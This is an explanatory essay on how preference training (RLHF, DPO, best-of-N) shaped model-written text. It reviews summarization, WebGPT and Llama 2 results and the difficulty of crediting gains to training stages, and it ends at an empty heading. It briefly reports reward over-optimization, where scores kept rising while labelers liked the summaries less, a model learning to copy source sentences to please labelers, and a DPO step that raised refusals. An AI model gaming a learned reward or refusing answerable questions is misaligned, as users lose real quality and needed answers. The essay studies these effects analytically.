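# Did preference training improve model-written text? The evidence, and what other stages contributed

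## How preference training works and what is in dispute

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, and developers build one in stages. The first and largest stage, pretraining, teaches the model to predict text. Later stages turn it into an assistant that answers requests. Preference training is any later stage in which the model learns from judgements, made by people or other models, about which output is better. Critics hold that preference training made model-written prose worse by making it blander, longer and more uniform (the degradation thesis). Defenders hold that it made the text worth reading. Both sides tend to compare a finished assistant with a raw pretrained model, but the two differ in several ways besides preference training.

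### From base model to assistant

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts, in a sequence of stages that became standard. It is a convenient example because it reports nearly every setting.

Pretraining came first. It adjusted the model's parameters to better predict each next token (a word or fragment of a word) in 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since web pages contain both. Few-shot prompting partly solves this problem without changing the parameters. The OpenAI team filled the prompt with posts followed by good summaries, which made another good summary the likely continuation.

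In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains further by imitating examples of good responses, called demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues used summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, from a filtered set of about 123,000. They argued that the training objective does not distinguish inventing a fact from picking the wrong synonym, and that it rewards the model for reproducing bad demonstrations as well as good ones.

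The team then had labelers read a post and two summaries of it and choose the better summary. The published dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons. The written instructions listed six criteria, with more weight on the earlier ones: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Style meant only that the summary should match the style of the post. Two labelers who judged the same pair agreed 72% of the time.

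A reward model turns these choices into a score for any text. It starts as a copy of the SFT model with an added layer that outputs a single number, and for each comparison it trains on this loss:

loss = −log σ( score of preferred text − score of rejected text )

σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which converts any number into a probability. If the preferred summary scores 1 point more than the rejected one, the reward model predicts that a judge will pick it 73% of the time, because σ(1) is 0.73. The loss is then −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the judge had picked the other summary, the gap would be −1, the predicted probability 27%, and the loss 1.31. If judges split 73 to 27 on similar pairs, a gap of 1 gives the lowest average loss. The gap therefore depends on how often judges choose one text over the other, and not on how much they like either. A text that 73% of judges slightly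 prefer will score higher than one that the other 27% strongly prefer.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts the parameters so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. With human comparisons behind the reward model, the whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The score alone makes a poor target. The reward model has trained on a narrow range of texts, and when Stiennon and colleagues pushed hard against an earlier version of theirs, the scores kept rising while labelers liked the summaries less and less, a failure known as over-optimization. So the full reward includes a deduction:

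reward = score − β × log( new probability of the text / starting probability of the text )

The new probability comes from the model in training, the starting probability comes from the SFT model it began as, and β sets how strongly moving away is penalized. The log ratio averaged over the model's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of distance between two distributions, so the penalty is called a KL penalty. For the final model of 6.7 billion parameters, β was 0.05 and the average log ratio was 14, which makes the penalty 0.05 × 14 = 0.7. Moving that far improves the training objective only if the average score rises by more than 0.7, a gap that corresponds to a predicted preference of 67%. A log ratio of 14 means that the new model gives a summary about 1.2 million times its old probability, or a factor of 1.4 per token over a summary of 40 tokens. Distance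 is quite sensitive to β. With a smaller model and one fixed reward model, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the average log ratio from 3.8 to 19.

The designers meant the penalty to keep outputs close to the kind of text that the reward model was trained on, and to deter the model from collapsing onto a single way of writing. That collapse is a risk because the distribution that maximizes this reward multiplies each text's starting probability by e^(score/β). With β at 0.05, a 1-point advantage multiplies a text's relative odds by e^20, or nearly half a billion. At that optimum, a style that judges favour 73 to 27 would make up almost all of the output, rather than 73% of it. Real training stops short of the optimum but moves towards it.

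Preference data can also be used without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the SFT model writes N candidates and a program keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Another method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. As *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains, DPO skips the reward model and needs no fresh samples while it runs. Its loss has the same form as the reward model's, with β times the log ratio in place of the score. Pipelines often combine several of these steps. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares checkpoints of OLMo 3, a family of open models trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers. Preference judgments also don't have to come from people. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes preference pairs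 for writing that were built by scoring the model's own samples with an in-house reward model.

### The case against and the case for

The essayist who writes as Gwern has made the fullest case that preference training reduces the variety of model output. In *Generative AI mode collapse* he describes models whose outputs cluster around a few typical ones after this training. Their prose starts to sound alike, and they steer unrhymed verse towards rhyme. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters each choice of token, stops producing different drafts, so a writer can no longer find a good one by generating many samples. Gwern concedes that developers accept this because preference training often greatly improves the default output, and because the loss shows only across a whole body of text, which casual users never examine.

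Gwern traces the blandness of tuned models' writing to the data. He argues in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* that preference datasets capture mass popularity and nobody's actual preferences. The DPO paper reported disagreement between people as high as 35% on simple summaries and gave this as a reason to use model judges instead. The loss formula supports his argument, at least where developers train one reward model on everyone's pooled choices. Gwern also reports that ordinary people asked to rate poems prefer the tuned models' work. This counts against the claim that the text got worse, but he takes it as evidence of the raters' poor judgment. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether ordinary readers' preferences settle what good writing is. If they do, the claim is in trouble from the start, but otherwise win rates (the share of comparisons in which judges prefer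 one system's output to another's) can't refute it.

In *‘The Fourth Truth Of Pain’ Graveyard*, Gwern describes asking successive models to finish a poem by William Empson. The models of late 2022 could suddenly rhyme, but he then found that they could do nothing else and that everything came out sentimental. Usable verse returned only in late 2024 and 2025. He attributes this mostly to "reasoning" models, which draft and revise before they answer, and to the laboratories' repairs to RLHF. This is thin evidence, because it comes from one reader and one poem, and by 2025 he was using a far more elaborate prompt that told the model to brainstorm, criticize and rewrite. His account also limits the thesis, because a fault that better RLHF can repair lies in how developers did the training. Gwern seems to agree, since he calls the problem tractable and says that what is lacking is motivation.

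Nathan Lambert, author of a book on RLHF and one of the people who train the Olmo models, arrives at a similar verdict from inside the trade. In Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid* he lists what holds the prose back:

- Style competes with helpfulness, clarity and honesty for weight in training, and it is the hardest of them to measure.
- Developers optimize for an average user, which suppresses quirks.
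- Good writing takes longer to read, and annotators whose pay depends on the number of items have a reason to hurry past it.
- Training picks up easier signals, such as flattery and length.
- Developers train models to be neutral, while the best writing has an opinion.

Commercial pressure then reinforces the choice. No developer will give up mathematics or coding for slightly better sentences, Lambert writes, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, whose prose was slightly better, because it was slow and uneconomic. He thinks base models show that language models are capable of great writing, though it is "far from reliable". Most of the problems he lists concern what developers ask judges to compare and how they pay them, and hardly any are defects of learning from comparisons itself.

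*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, makes the opposing claim just as boldly, positing that the superior writing of language models is "fundamentally driven by RLHF". Many on the team had initially favoured demonstrations. They changed their minds on the grounds that a model fine-tuned on demonstrations imitates the worst annotators as well as the best, and can write no better than the best of them. Comparisons avoid this limit because a person can tell which of two paragraphs is better without being able to write either. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) adds that the model learns from contrasts among its own responses and so explores outputs that no annotator would have demonstrated. Similarly, Index SLM's developers use preference data for open-ended writing because a single reference answer is rarely the one best answer. The supporting results begin with the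 2020 summaries, which labelers preferred to the human-written ones in the dataset, and InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model.

The ceiling argument explains how preference training could make a model's prose better than the demonstrations it was trained on. Meta's report offers support by claiming that models surpassed human annotators "in certain tasks", but this does not establish that they did so in prose. Even if the argument is right, quality is still limited by how well annotators judge writing, rather than how well they write, and they judge it under the instructions and rates of pay that Lambert complains about.

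*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) proposes that models write coherent long texts after RLHF by concentrating probability on stretches of wording that recur across outputs and serve as scaffolding. If so, the coherence that defenders of preference training praise and the sameness that critics object to have the same cause.

### Three senses of "better"

People who disagree about whether preference training improved text are often talking about different qualities. One is whether the text does what the reader asked, such as summarizing a post instead of continuing it, or stopping at the requested length. Another is whether it is accurate and clear. A third is whether the prose is better, with livelier wording, less padding and a distinctive voice.

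A comparison records only a single choice, even when several of these considerations went into it. Stiennon and colleagues print an example that they selected for its difficulty. A bride-to-be writes that she dreads shopping for a dress because her mother left when she was 14 and she may break down in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses, which she never said, but covers more of her situation. The other is entirely accurate but reduces the post to a fear of crying and causing offence. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. Neither summary is well written, but the vote was not about the quality of the prose.

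A single training step can also improve one quality while worsening another. *Stick to What You Know* found that the DPO step in the OLMo 3 models increased both the number of claims that sources support and the number of refusals. Accuracy improved, but the models were worse at getting the job done for readers whose questions went unanswered.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, recommends for similar reasons that developers split annotation into separate dimensions. He also says an annotator's judgement may extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, supply evidence about some fact, or carry authority because the annotators represent the public. The 2020 project openly used annotation in the first way. Its researchers defined the goal as summaries that were good according to their own judgement, and they trained labelers to agree with them. A win in that project therefore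 reflects the standard of people who cared most about essence and clarity. It is decent evidence that the summaries served their purpose and were accurate and clear, but weak evidence about their prose. The degradation thesis is mainly about prose, so it can be true even if the summaries improved in those other ways.

Variety is harder to assess because it is a property of a set of texts. A judge who compares two outputs at a time can prefer the tuned model's every time without noticing that it keeps producing the same story.

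### Crediting a gain to a stage

If the assistant's text is better in one of these senses, a researcher compares the model's text before and after each stage of the pipeline to learn which stage improved it.

| Comparison | What it isolates | What it leaves mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against the same model with a few-shot prompt | The prompt, since no parameter differs | Whether the examples taught the task or only the format |
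| Prompted base model against SFT model | What training on demonstrations adds to what a prompt can already draw out | The number and kind of examples: a handful in the prompt, many thousands in training |
| SFT model against SFT plus preference training | What judgements add to that particular SFT model | Extra human labour, extra training, longer outputs |

The measured gain from preference training can depend on which earlier model is the baseline. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their 6.7-billion-parameter Reddit models on news articles, labelers scored the summaries from 1 to 7. The prompted base model averaged 4.6, the SFT model 4.41 and the preference-trained model 5.25. Preference training raised the score by 0.84 over the SFT model, but by only 0.65 over the prompted base model, because SFT on Reddit posts had made the news summaries slightly worse. Some of the gain over the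 SFT model may therefore be recovery of quality lost during SFT. These comparisons need caution because the base model's prompt contained news summaries, which the SFT model had never trained on. The preference-trained model also wrote longer summaries (175 characters on average, against 142 and 127 for the other two), and longer summaries tended to score higher in all three systems.

The last comparison also doesn't control for the cost of collecting data. Labelers spent thousands of hours on the preference comparisons. A fair baseline would have been an SFT model trained on demonstrations that cost as much to collect, but Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford one. Their result shows what preference data added to the demonstrations they had. It doesn't show whether the same effort put into better demonstrations would have worked as well.

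Even a perfect set of comparisons would not show how to divide the credit between SFT and preference training, because the gain from each depends on the other. In an invented example scored out of 10, a base model earns 2 and SFT raises it to 4. Preference training applied straight to the base model raises it only to 2.5, because the outputs are so rarely on topic that judges have little to choose between. SFT followed by preference training reaches 6. Preference training therefore adds 0.5 on its own and 2 after SFT. The gains from each stage alone sum to 2.5, but the joint gain is 4, so the remaining 1.5 comes from the combination. Averaging each stage's gain over the two orders gives SFT 2.75 and preference training 1.25, but this split is a convention and doesn't predict what would happen if a developer dropped a stage.

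In real pipelines, preference training builds on the SFT model. In the 2020 summarization pipeline, the SFT model supplied many of the summaries that labelers compared, the starting parameters of the reward model, and the reference point for the KL penalty. The *Survey of Large Language Models* also notes that RLHF relies on a strong SFT model to start from. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) tested this directly by skipping its dedicated SFT stage and applying DPO to an existing instruction-tuned model. Results fell on both the target task and instruction following.

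Stages can also overlap, making some of the same improvements, so that their separate gains add up to more than the gain from using them together. *Stick to What You Know* reports training the OLMo 3 base model with SFT alone, on demonstrations rewritten to fit the model's existing knowledge. On one test of factual accuracy, the resulting model had a higher share of supported claims than any of the official checkpoints, including those after DPO and reinforcement learning. The official DPO step did improve accuracy over the SFT model it started from, but there might have been less to improve if that model had been trained on different demonstrations.

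*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), a study of values rather than prose, notes that a single sequence of stages cannot separate the effect of the current stage from effects inherited from earlier ones. It therefore compares models trained along five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by GRPO (another reinforcement learning algorithm), and SFT followed by both in either order. SFT always came first because without it the models did not answer in a form that the later stages could use. Few studies of writing quality have the budget to train models along five paths.

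The same caution applies to losses, which critics have wrongly blamed on RLHF before. A widely read post on the forum LessWrong, first titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", was based on the odd behaviour of OpenAI's text-davinci-002. A later correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, reported that OpenAI had not trained that model with RLHF. The company had used a different method on the same human feedback data. That is still preference training in the broad sense, but reinforcement learning did not cause the behaviour. A follow-up, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared text-davinci-002 with a model that OpenAI had trained with RLHF and found that one notorious collapse, onto the number 97, was absent from the RLHF model. Commenters then pointed out that the follow-up had used the wrong model as its base model.

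Later studies have better records but still disagree about which training stage reduces variety most. *Mind the Gap* (2025) measured variety in stories after each training stage of the OLMo models and found the largest effect at DPO. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that other studies have attributed the loss to the reward step in creative tasks and to SFT in reasoning. Base models have also become a less clean baseline. Gwern observes that so much ChatGPT text now circulates online that even models without RLHF imitate its style, so a recent base model may already have some of the style that a comparison would attribute to preference training.

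## Summaries trained on human comparisons

The earliest experiments avoid the contamination that Gwern describes, because their base models predate ChatGPT. They also suit the question well, because a summary has a clear purpose and the datasets include a human-written summary of every document (the reference summary) for comparison. Most of these experiments measured whether a summary contained the right information. Only one, in 2019, also asked labelers to judge style separately.

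### Two experiments from 2019

Researchers who trained summarizers by reinforcement learning had mostly used ROUGE as the reward. ROUGE counts the words and short word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE scores with crowd workers' ratings for summaries of 500 news articles, each with four summaries by machines and one by a human. ROUGE is decent at ranking whole systems, but its correlation with the ratings of individual summaries was below 0.3. About 60% of the summaries with good ROUGE scores were not good according to the raters.

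The team then trained a reward model on those 2,500 rated summaries, and the correlation rose to 0.5. Some of the gain came from pretraining. The best version encoded the text with BERT, an early pretrained language model, while versions with older text encoders reached only 0.32 and 0.35 on the same ratings.

Böhm and colleagues tested whether a better reward gives better summaries. They took an existing system that picks sentences from an article and rephrases them, and replaced its ROUGE reward with the learned one. Three people rated the results for 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3. The average rating rose from 1.75 to 2.20, although ROUGE scores fell. The new version got the higher rating on 75% of the articles, against 15% for the old one. The test was small but well controlled, since a stopping rule kept the summaries about as long as before. The learned reward trained only the part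 of the system that picks sentences, not the part that rephrases them. The summaries improved because they contained better-chosen material and less repetition.

In the same month, OpenAI applied human comparisons to a general language model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and asked labelers to pick the best of four outputs. In the style experiment, the model added about a sentence to a passage from a book. One group of labelers chose the happiest continuation and another chose the most vividly descriptive. After the model was tuned on 5,000 choices, labelers preferred its continuation to the untuned model's in 88% of cases for happiness and 86% for description.

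One passage ends with a woman called Ailia looking behind her to check that nobody is following. The untuned model continued, "There were no signs of anyone." The tuned model wrote, "Kaya crouched low, her eyes wide in the moonlight." The tuned model's sentence is more vivid, but it names a character who isn't in the passage. Preference data can evidently teach a quality of prose when the instructions ask for it. But one sentence judged on one criterion is little evidence of whether anyone would want to read a chapter written this way.

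The summarization results looked even better at first. After the model was trained on 60,000 human choices, labelers preferred its summaries to the human references for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues rightly found this worrying, because their model had learned to copy whole sentences from the source. It did so 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. A program that just returned the document's first three sentences beat the trained model on 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

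One benefit of copying was accuracy, since a copied sentence usually stays true. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The researchers themselves checked 30 Reddit summaries from each system and found 26 accurate ones from the preference-trained model and 8 from the SFT model, which often swapped names or merged sentences that did not belong together. On news, the counts were 29 and 19.

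Labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written, and accuracy doesn't explain why. The researchers suspected that labelers were using copying as a quick check, since spotting a familiar sentence is much faster than verifying a paraphrase. The agreement figures support this. Given four Reddit summaries, two of the researchers chose the same one about 60% of the time, while a researcher and a labeler did so less than half the time (the paper gives both 46% and 38%). Guessing would produce 25% agreement.

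The starting model also affected the results. When the team ran the same preference training on the SFT model instead of the base model, whole-sentence copying fell to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news. Accuracy also fell, to 11 of 30 summaries on Reddit and 20 of 30 on news, and labelers liked these summaries less than the copied ones from the model that skipped SFT. SFT had taught the model to paraphrase but not to do it accurately, and preference training did little to correct this.

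### Changing the labelers

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues kept most of this method but overhauled how they collected data. In 2019, labels arrived while the model was training, so the team often discovered careless work only after it had shaped the reward model. The 2020 team instead sent out large batches of comparisons between rounds of training. New labelers went through paid training, in which they saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Labelers could raise difficult cases in a shared chat room, and the team dismissed the weakest performers. Labelers were paid by the hour, which removes the incentive to hurry that Lambert complains about. They also wrote down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the post, because a reader who already knows the story will miss some ambiguities.

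On a sample of pairs, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). Labelers therefore agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other, which was far from true in 2019.

The material also changed. Filtering reduced about 3 million Reddit posts to 123,000, keeping only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens to limit the effect of length on the judgements. Around two thirds of the posts are about relationships. The team avoided training on news because copying an article's opening sentences works too well as a summary. On Reddit, these labelers rated copying poorly, whereas the 2019 labelers had preferred the first three sentences of a post to its human-written summary 97% of the time. The two studies filtered the posts differently, but a reversal this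 large mostly reflects who the labelers were and what they had been taught to look for.

This matters for every win rate in the literature. The 96% from 2019 is less trustworthy than the lower figures from 2020, although both measure how often labelers preferred a model's summaries of Reddit posts to human references.

### What the labelers preferred

Summaries from the preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters beat the human references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter preference-trained model reached about 70%. On this task, training on human preferences improved summaries more than a tenfold increase in model size did.

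Some of that lead came from length, because the preference-trained models wrote summaries near the top of the permitted range. To separate length from the rest, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the comparisons, which amounts to this model:

log-odds that a judge prefers A to B = (strength of A's system − strength of B's system) + b × log(length of A / length of B)

The fit estimates b, the advantage from being longer. Setting the two lengths equal makes the last term zero and leaves the preference that length doesn't explain. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate over the references then drops by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. Length explains about a third of its lead over the SFT model of the same size. This correction may be too large, since a longer summary can be better because it covers more of the story. It is also specific to a task with a 48-token limit,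 which kept every system's summaries short.

The paper prints one short post in full with three summaries of it. In the post, a 20-year-old man asks what to bring and do on his first ever date, which is tomorrow. He says he had a girlfriend for three years but never went on actual dates. He met his date at a festival a few days ago, and they are cycling to the beach. He is nervous and excited.

- The reference, written by the man himself, begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified." It then asks what to bring and do.
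- The SFT model's summary mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago, and asks the same two questions.
- The preference-trained model's summary opens "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach." It asks for tips, adds that he is a bit nervous and excited, and closes with thanks.

The reference summary is misleading because someone who hadn't read the post would think it was about a man dating again after a long relationship. It also exaggerates his nervousness as terror. The SFT summary is accurate but omits that this is his first date, which is why he is asking. The preference-trained summary includes that fact, the timing and the mood, and omits only the festival. It is the most useful of the three for someone deciding what advice to give, and also the longest, at 28 words against 25 for the SFT summary and 21 for the reference. None of the three is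 well written, and the closing thanks is unnecessary. The researchers chose this post because it was short, so it illustrates the result but doesn't add to the evidence for it.

A separate set of ratings shows where the improvement lay. Labelers scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality:

- Coverage asks whether a reader who sees only the summary gets the important information.
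- Accuracy asks whether the post supports every statement, and a single unsupported detail, however small, limits the score to 5.
- Coherence asks whether the summary is easy to understand by itself and free of errors in English.
- Overall quality asks how well the summary represents the post, taking in the other three and anything else that seems important.

The preference-trained models beat the SFT models on all four scales, with the largest gain in coverage. The 6.7-billion-parameter model got a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the SFT model and 23% for the reference summaries. Every system scored well on coherence, including the models that were only pretrained and prompted. The models could already write readable sentences before preference training, which mainly improved what the sentences conveyed. No scale measured whether the writing was lively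 or distinctive.

The copying of 2019 did not return. By a measure of shared word pairs, the large preference-trained model's summaries overlapped with the Reddit posts by 46%, slightly less than the SFT model's 49% and well below the prompted base model's 61%. (The smaller preference-trained model did copy slightly more than its SFT counterpart.)

Results on news suggest that the preference-trained model had learned something more general than how to please readers of Reddit advice. Its summaries averaged 5.25 out of 7, close to the 5.4 of a same-sized model fine-tuned on news summaries, and were little more than half as long. Its scores rose by 0.87 for every additional 100 characters, so Stiennon and colleagues expect that it would do better still at about 300 characters, the usual length for news. Few of its summaries were anywhere near that long, though. The news references are also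 weak, so nearly matching a model trained on them is a modest achievement. More persuasively, the reward model agreed with labelers on 66.5% of news comparisons, almost as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9%).

### The same search with a different score

These gains might have come from optimizing hard for any sensible score, rather than from human judgements in particular. Stiennon and colleagues tested this with best-of-N sampling. They drew up to 2,048 summaries of a post from the 1.3-billion-parameter SFT model and selected the best by ROUGE in one run and by a reward model in another, keeping the SFT model and the search method the same.

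Labelers' preference for summaries selected by ROUGE peaked earlier and at a much lower level than their preference for those selected by the reward model. ROUGE did worse even though it is computed using a human summary of the same post, while the reward model uses only the post and the candidate summary. The result therefore depended on the content of the human judgements as well as the amount of search.

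The researchers also measured how often various scores agreed with a labeler's choice between two Reddit summaries from the same 6.7-billion-parameter model:

| Predictor of the labeler's choice | Both summaries from the SFT model | Both summaries from the preference-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 71% | 60% |
| Reward model | 70% | 62% |
| Length (pick the longer) | 57% | 56% |
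| ROUGE | 57% | 50% |
| Probability under the SFT model | 54% | 47% |

ROUGE predicted which summary people would prefer no better than picking the longer one did on the SFT model's summaries, and no better than chance on the preference-trained model's. The probability the SFT model assigned to a summary (last row), which is what imitation maximizes, also gave no useful indication of which of the preference-trained model's summaries people would prefer. The reward model still did about as well as a second person, although the figure for the second person in the right-hand column has a standard error of 6 points.

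Tests with altered summaries give some idea of what the reward model had learned. When labelers made small edits to improve summaries, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and 84% of people preferred it. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that actions were attributed to the wrong person, the model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. Its faults included a bias towards longer summaries.

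Best-of-N sampling also helps show how much each stage contributed. At the same average reward, labelers judged summaries from best-of-N sampling and from reinforcement learning to be about equally good. Since best-of-N only selects from the SFT model's outputs, the SFT model could already produce summaries of that quality, but rarely did. Over the range this comparison covers, preference data made good summaries common but didn't give the model a new ability.

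### Why comparisons can teach more than imitation

Stiennon and colleagues argued that training a model to imitate demonstrations treats an invented fact like a poorly chosen synonym. The loss on each token of a demonstration is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to that token. Suppose a demonstration says that the date is at the beach, and the model gives "beach" a probability of 0.5. The loss on that word is 0.69 whether the other half of the probability is on "seaside" or on "cinema", although only "cinema" would make the summary false. A labeler who compares summaries will reject one that says "cinema" but will hardly care if it says "seaside". Over many comparisons, the reward model learns which differences matter to readers.

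Their other complaint, that imitation copies weak demonstrations along with good ones, fits their results. The SFT model earned the top score about as often as the reference summaries did, as it should if it faithfully copied writers of uneven quality. Another problem is that SFT shows the model only text written by people. When the model writes on its own, it has to continue from its own text, and an early mistake can lead to others that no demonstration taught it to avoid. People compare the model's own outputs, so the comparisons address mistakes it actually makes.

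Meta argues that people can judge text better than they can write it. Coyne makes the more general point that RLHF suits intuitions that are easy to elicit and hard to formalize. *A Survey of Large Language Models* adds the practical advantage that annotators differ less in their choices than in the demonstrations they write. But a judge doesn't have to be very good for selection to work, as simple arithmetic shows.

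A mediocre judge that can't write can still pick a draft much better than a typical one if it has many to choose from. Suppose the quality of a model's drafts and the judge's scores are jointly normal with correlation r. The best of 64 drafts will on average be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in quality, and the draft the judge scores highest will on average be r × 2.3 above it. With r at 0.5, roughly what Böhm and colleagues' reward model reached, that is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is better than nearly nine drafts in ten.

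The calculation assumes that the judges' errors are random. If judges share a mistake, selection will favour it as efficiently as it favours quality. In 2019, for example, labelers could judge summaries without having to write them, and their choices trained the model to copy from the source text.

### Better than the annotators?

If judging is easier than writing, a model trained on comparisons should be able to write better than the people who wrote its demonstrations. The Reddit summaries can't settle this, because the references were quick one-line summaries that Reddit users added to the end of their own posts, and the labelers who made the comparisons wrote none of them.

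Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, made a fairer comparison. They trained GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, to search the web through a text-only browser and answer questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Paid contractors used the same browser to research and write about 6,000 demonstration answers. Labelers compared about 21,500 pairs of model answers. The instructions for both jobs stressed similar criteria: relevance, coherence and support from trustworthy sources. The final system used best-of-64 sampling from an SFT model with 175 billion parameters.

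Labelers preferred WebGPT's answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues put less weight on the second figure because Reddit answers look different, so labelers could often guess which was which, and because many questions on the forum had attracted only a few low-effort replies.

The researchers concluded that human feedback was essential, because a perfect imitator should win only half the time against the people it imitates. They added that imitation might still pass 50% if the model made fewer random errors than its teachers. Their other results suggest that it did not. The 64-answer system beat the plain SFT model 68% of the time. If win rates combine in the way that the reward model's formula assumes, then the SFT model would have won about 37% of the time against the demonstrators:

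log-odds of 56% = 0.24; log-odds of 68% = 0.75; 0.24 − 0.75 = −0.51, which corresponds to 37%

The version trained with PPO beat the SFT model only 58% of the time, so by the same calculation it would beat the demonstrators about 45% of the time. Only the system that chose among 64 attempts beat the demonstrators, with a win rate of 56%, and it had an advantage unrelated to writing. Each attempt was a new session of web research, so the system could visit far more pages than a contractor who answered once, and then pick the answer with the best evidence. The result therefore gives only modest support to the ceiling argument. It shows that selection by a learned judge can exceed the demonstrators at researching and explaining, but not whether it can do so in style.

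The data in *Llama 2* give less support than one might expect to Meta's claim that RLHF takes a model's writing beyond its annotators' level. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, after finding that a small set of careful ones worked better than millions from outside sources. Researchers then compared 180 of the annotators' answers with the SFT model's and judged the model's to be "often competitive". Meta therefore moved its annotation budget to comparisons. The result also suggests that imitation alone had brought the model close to the annotators' level before any preference training.

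Meta then collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, about 50 for every demonstration. Annotators chose the more helpful or the safer of two answers, following separate guidelines for each criterion. They did not rate writing quality on its own, so it could influence the reward model only by making an answer seem more helpful.

Annotators also recorded how much better their choice was, on a scale of four steps. Meta used this to change the loss that the reward model trains on:

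loss = −log σ( score of preferred text − score of rejected text − m )

The margin m is larger when the annotator saw a clear difference, so training pushes the two scores further apart for stronger preferences. On Meta's helpfulness test, the reward model agreed with annotators on 81% of pairs where one answer was significantly better, but only 68% where it was better, 61% where it was slightly better, and 55% where the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure.

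People are good at judging when one answer is plainly worse, and a model can learn this from them. When both answers are competent, the model's learned judgement is only a little better than chance. Two decent paragraphs that differ in rhythm or word choice probably both seem competent to most annotators, so the claim that models surpass human authors has the least support in these aspects of writing.

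### The demonstrations nobody bought

Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 test of SFT against preference training changed both the form of the data and the standard behind it, because they could not afford demonstrations as costly as their comparisons. The demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users had written without instructions. The comparisons came from labelers who chose between summaries, and whom the researchers had coached for months to share the researchers' idea of a good summary. Preference training's advantage over SFT in these results is therefore partly due to the labelers' greater care, but nobody measured how much.

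WebGPT allows a rough estimate of how many demonstrations would match the gains from preference training, because its demonstrators were paid and instructed. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of demonstrations raised the SFT model's reward score by about 0.13 points, on a scale where a 1-point advantage corresponds to a 73% preference. The model trained with reinforcement learning (PPO) was preferred to the SFT model 58% of the time, which corresponds to 0.32 points, or about two and a half doublings. By this estimate, some 34,000 demonstrations would have matched PPO, which used 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons. Matching the 64-answer system's 68% win rate would take nearly six doublings, or more than 300,000 demonstrations.

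Both figures extrapolate a trend far beyond the 6,000 demonstrations it was based on, and the larger one is close to a guess. Much of the gap the team first saw between the SFT and PPO models also disappeared when they properly tuned the SFT model's training time and sampling temperature. Better demonstrations and a well-tuned baseline could therefore plausibly have closed most of the gap between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It is much harder to see how they could have replaced the reward model for choosing among many attempts.

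## From continuing text to following instructions

The models in the summarization experiments always had the same task, whereas an assistant has to infer the task from each request. In January 2022, OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human comparisons covering the full range of its customers' requests. More than half of those requests were for new text or ideas.

### What a base model does with a request

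OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the post that announced InstructGPT, includes the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued the text with four more requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT gave a brief answer, saying that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back so that everyone could see them.

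GPT-3 had continued the prompt as if it came from a list of classroom exercises. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, gives a similar example. A labeler asked for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini that broke off just before the baking step, and GPT-3 continued the recipe with that step.

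To get useful work out of a base model, a user has to write the start of a document that would naturally continue with the answer. The paper's examples of prompts for GPT-3 include a list of baby names that stops at the number 3. Another gives a difficult passage, followed by a parent introducing a plain-language version for a second grader. Writing such prompts takes skill. Plain requests sometimes work, though. GPT-3 answered one question about a piece of code in about half of its attempts.

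### How OpenAI built InstructGPT

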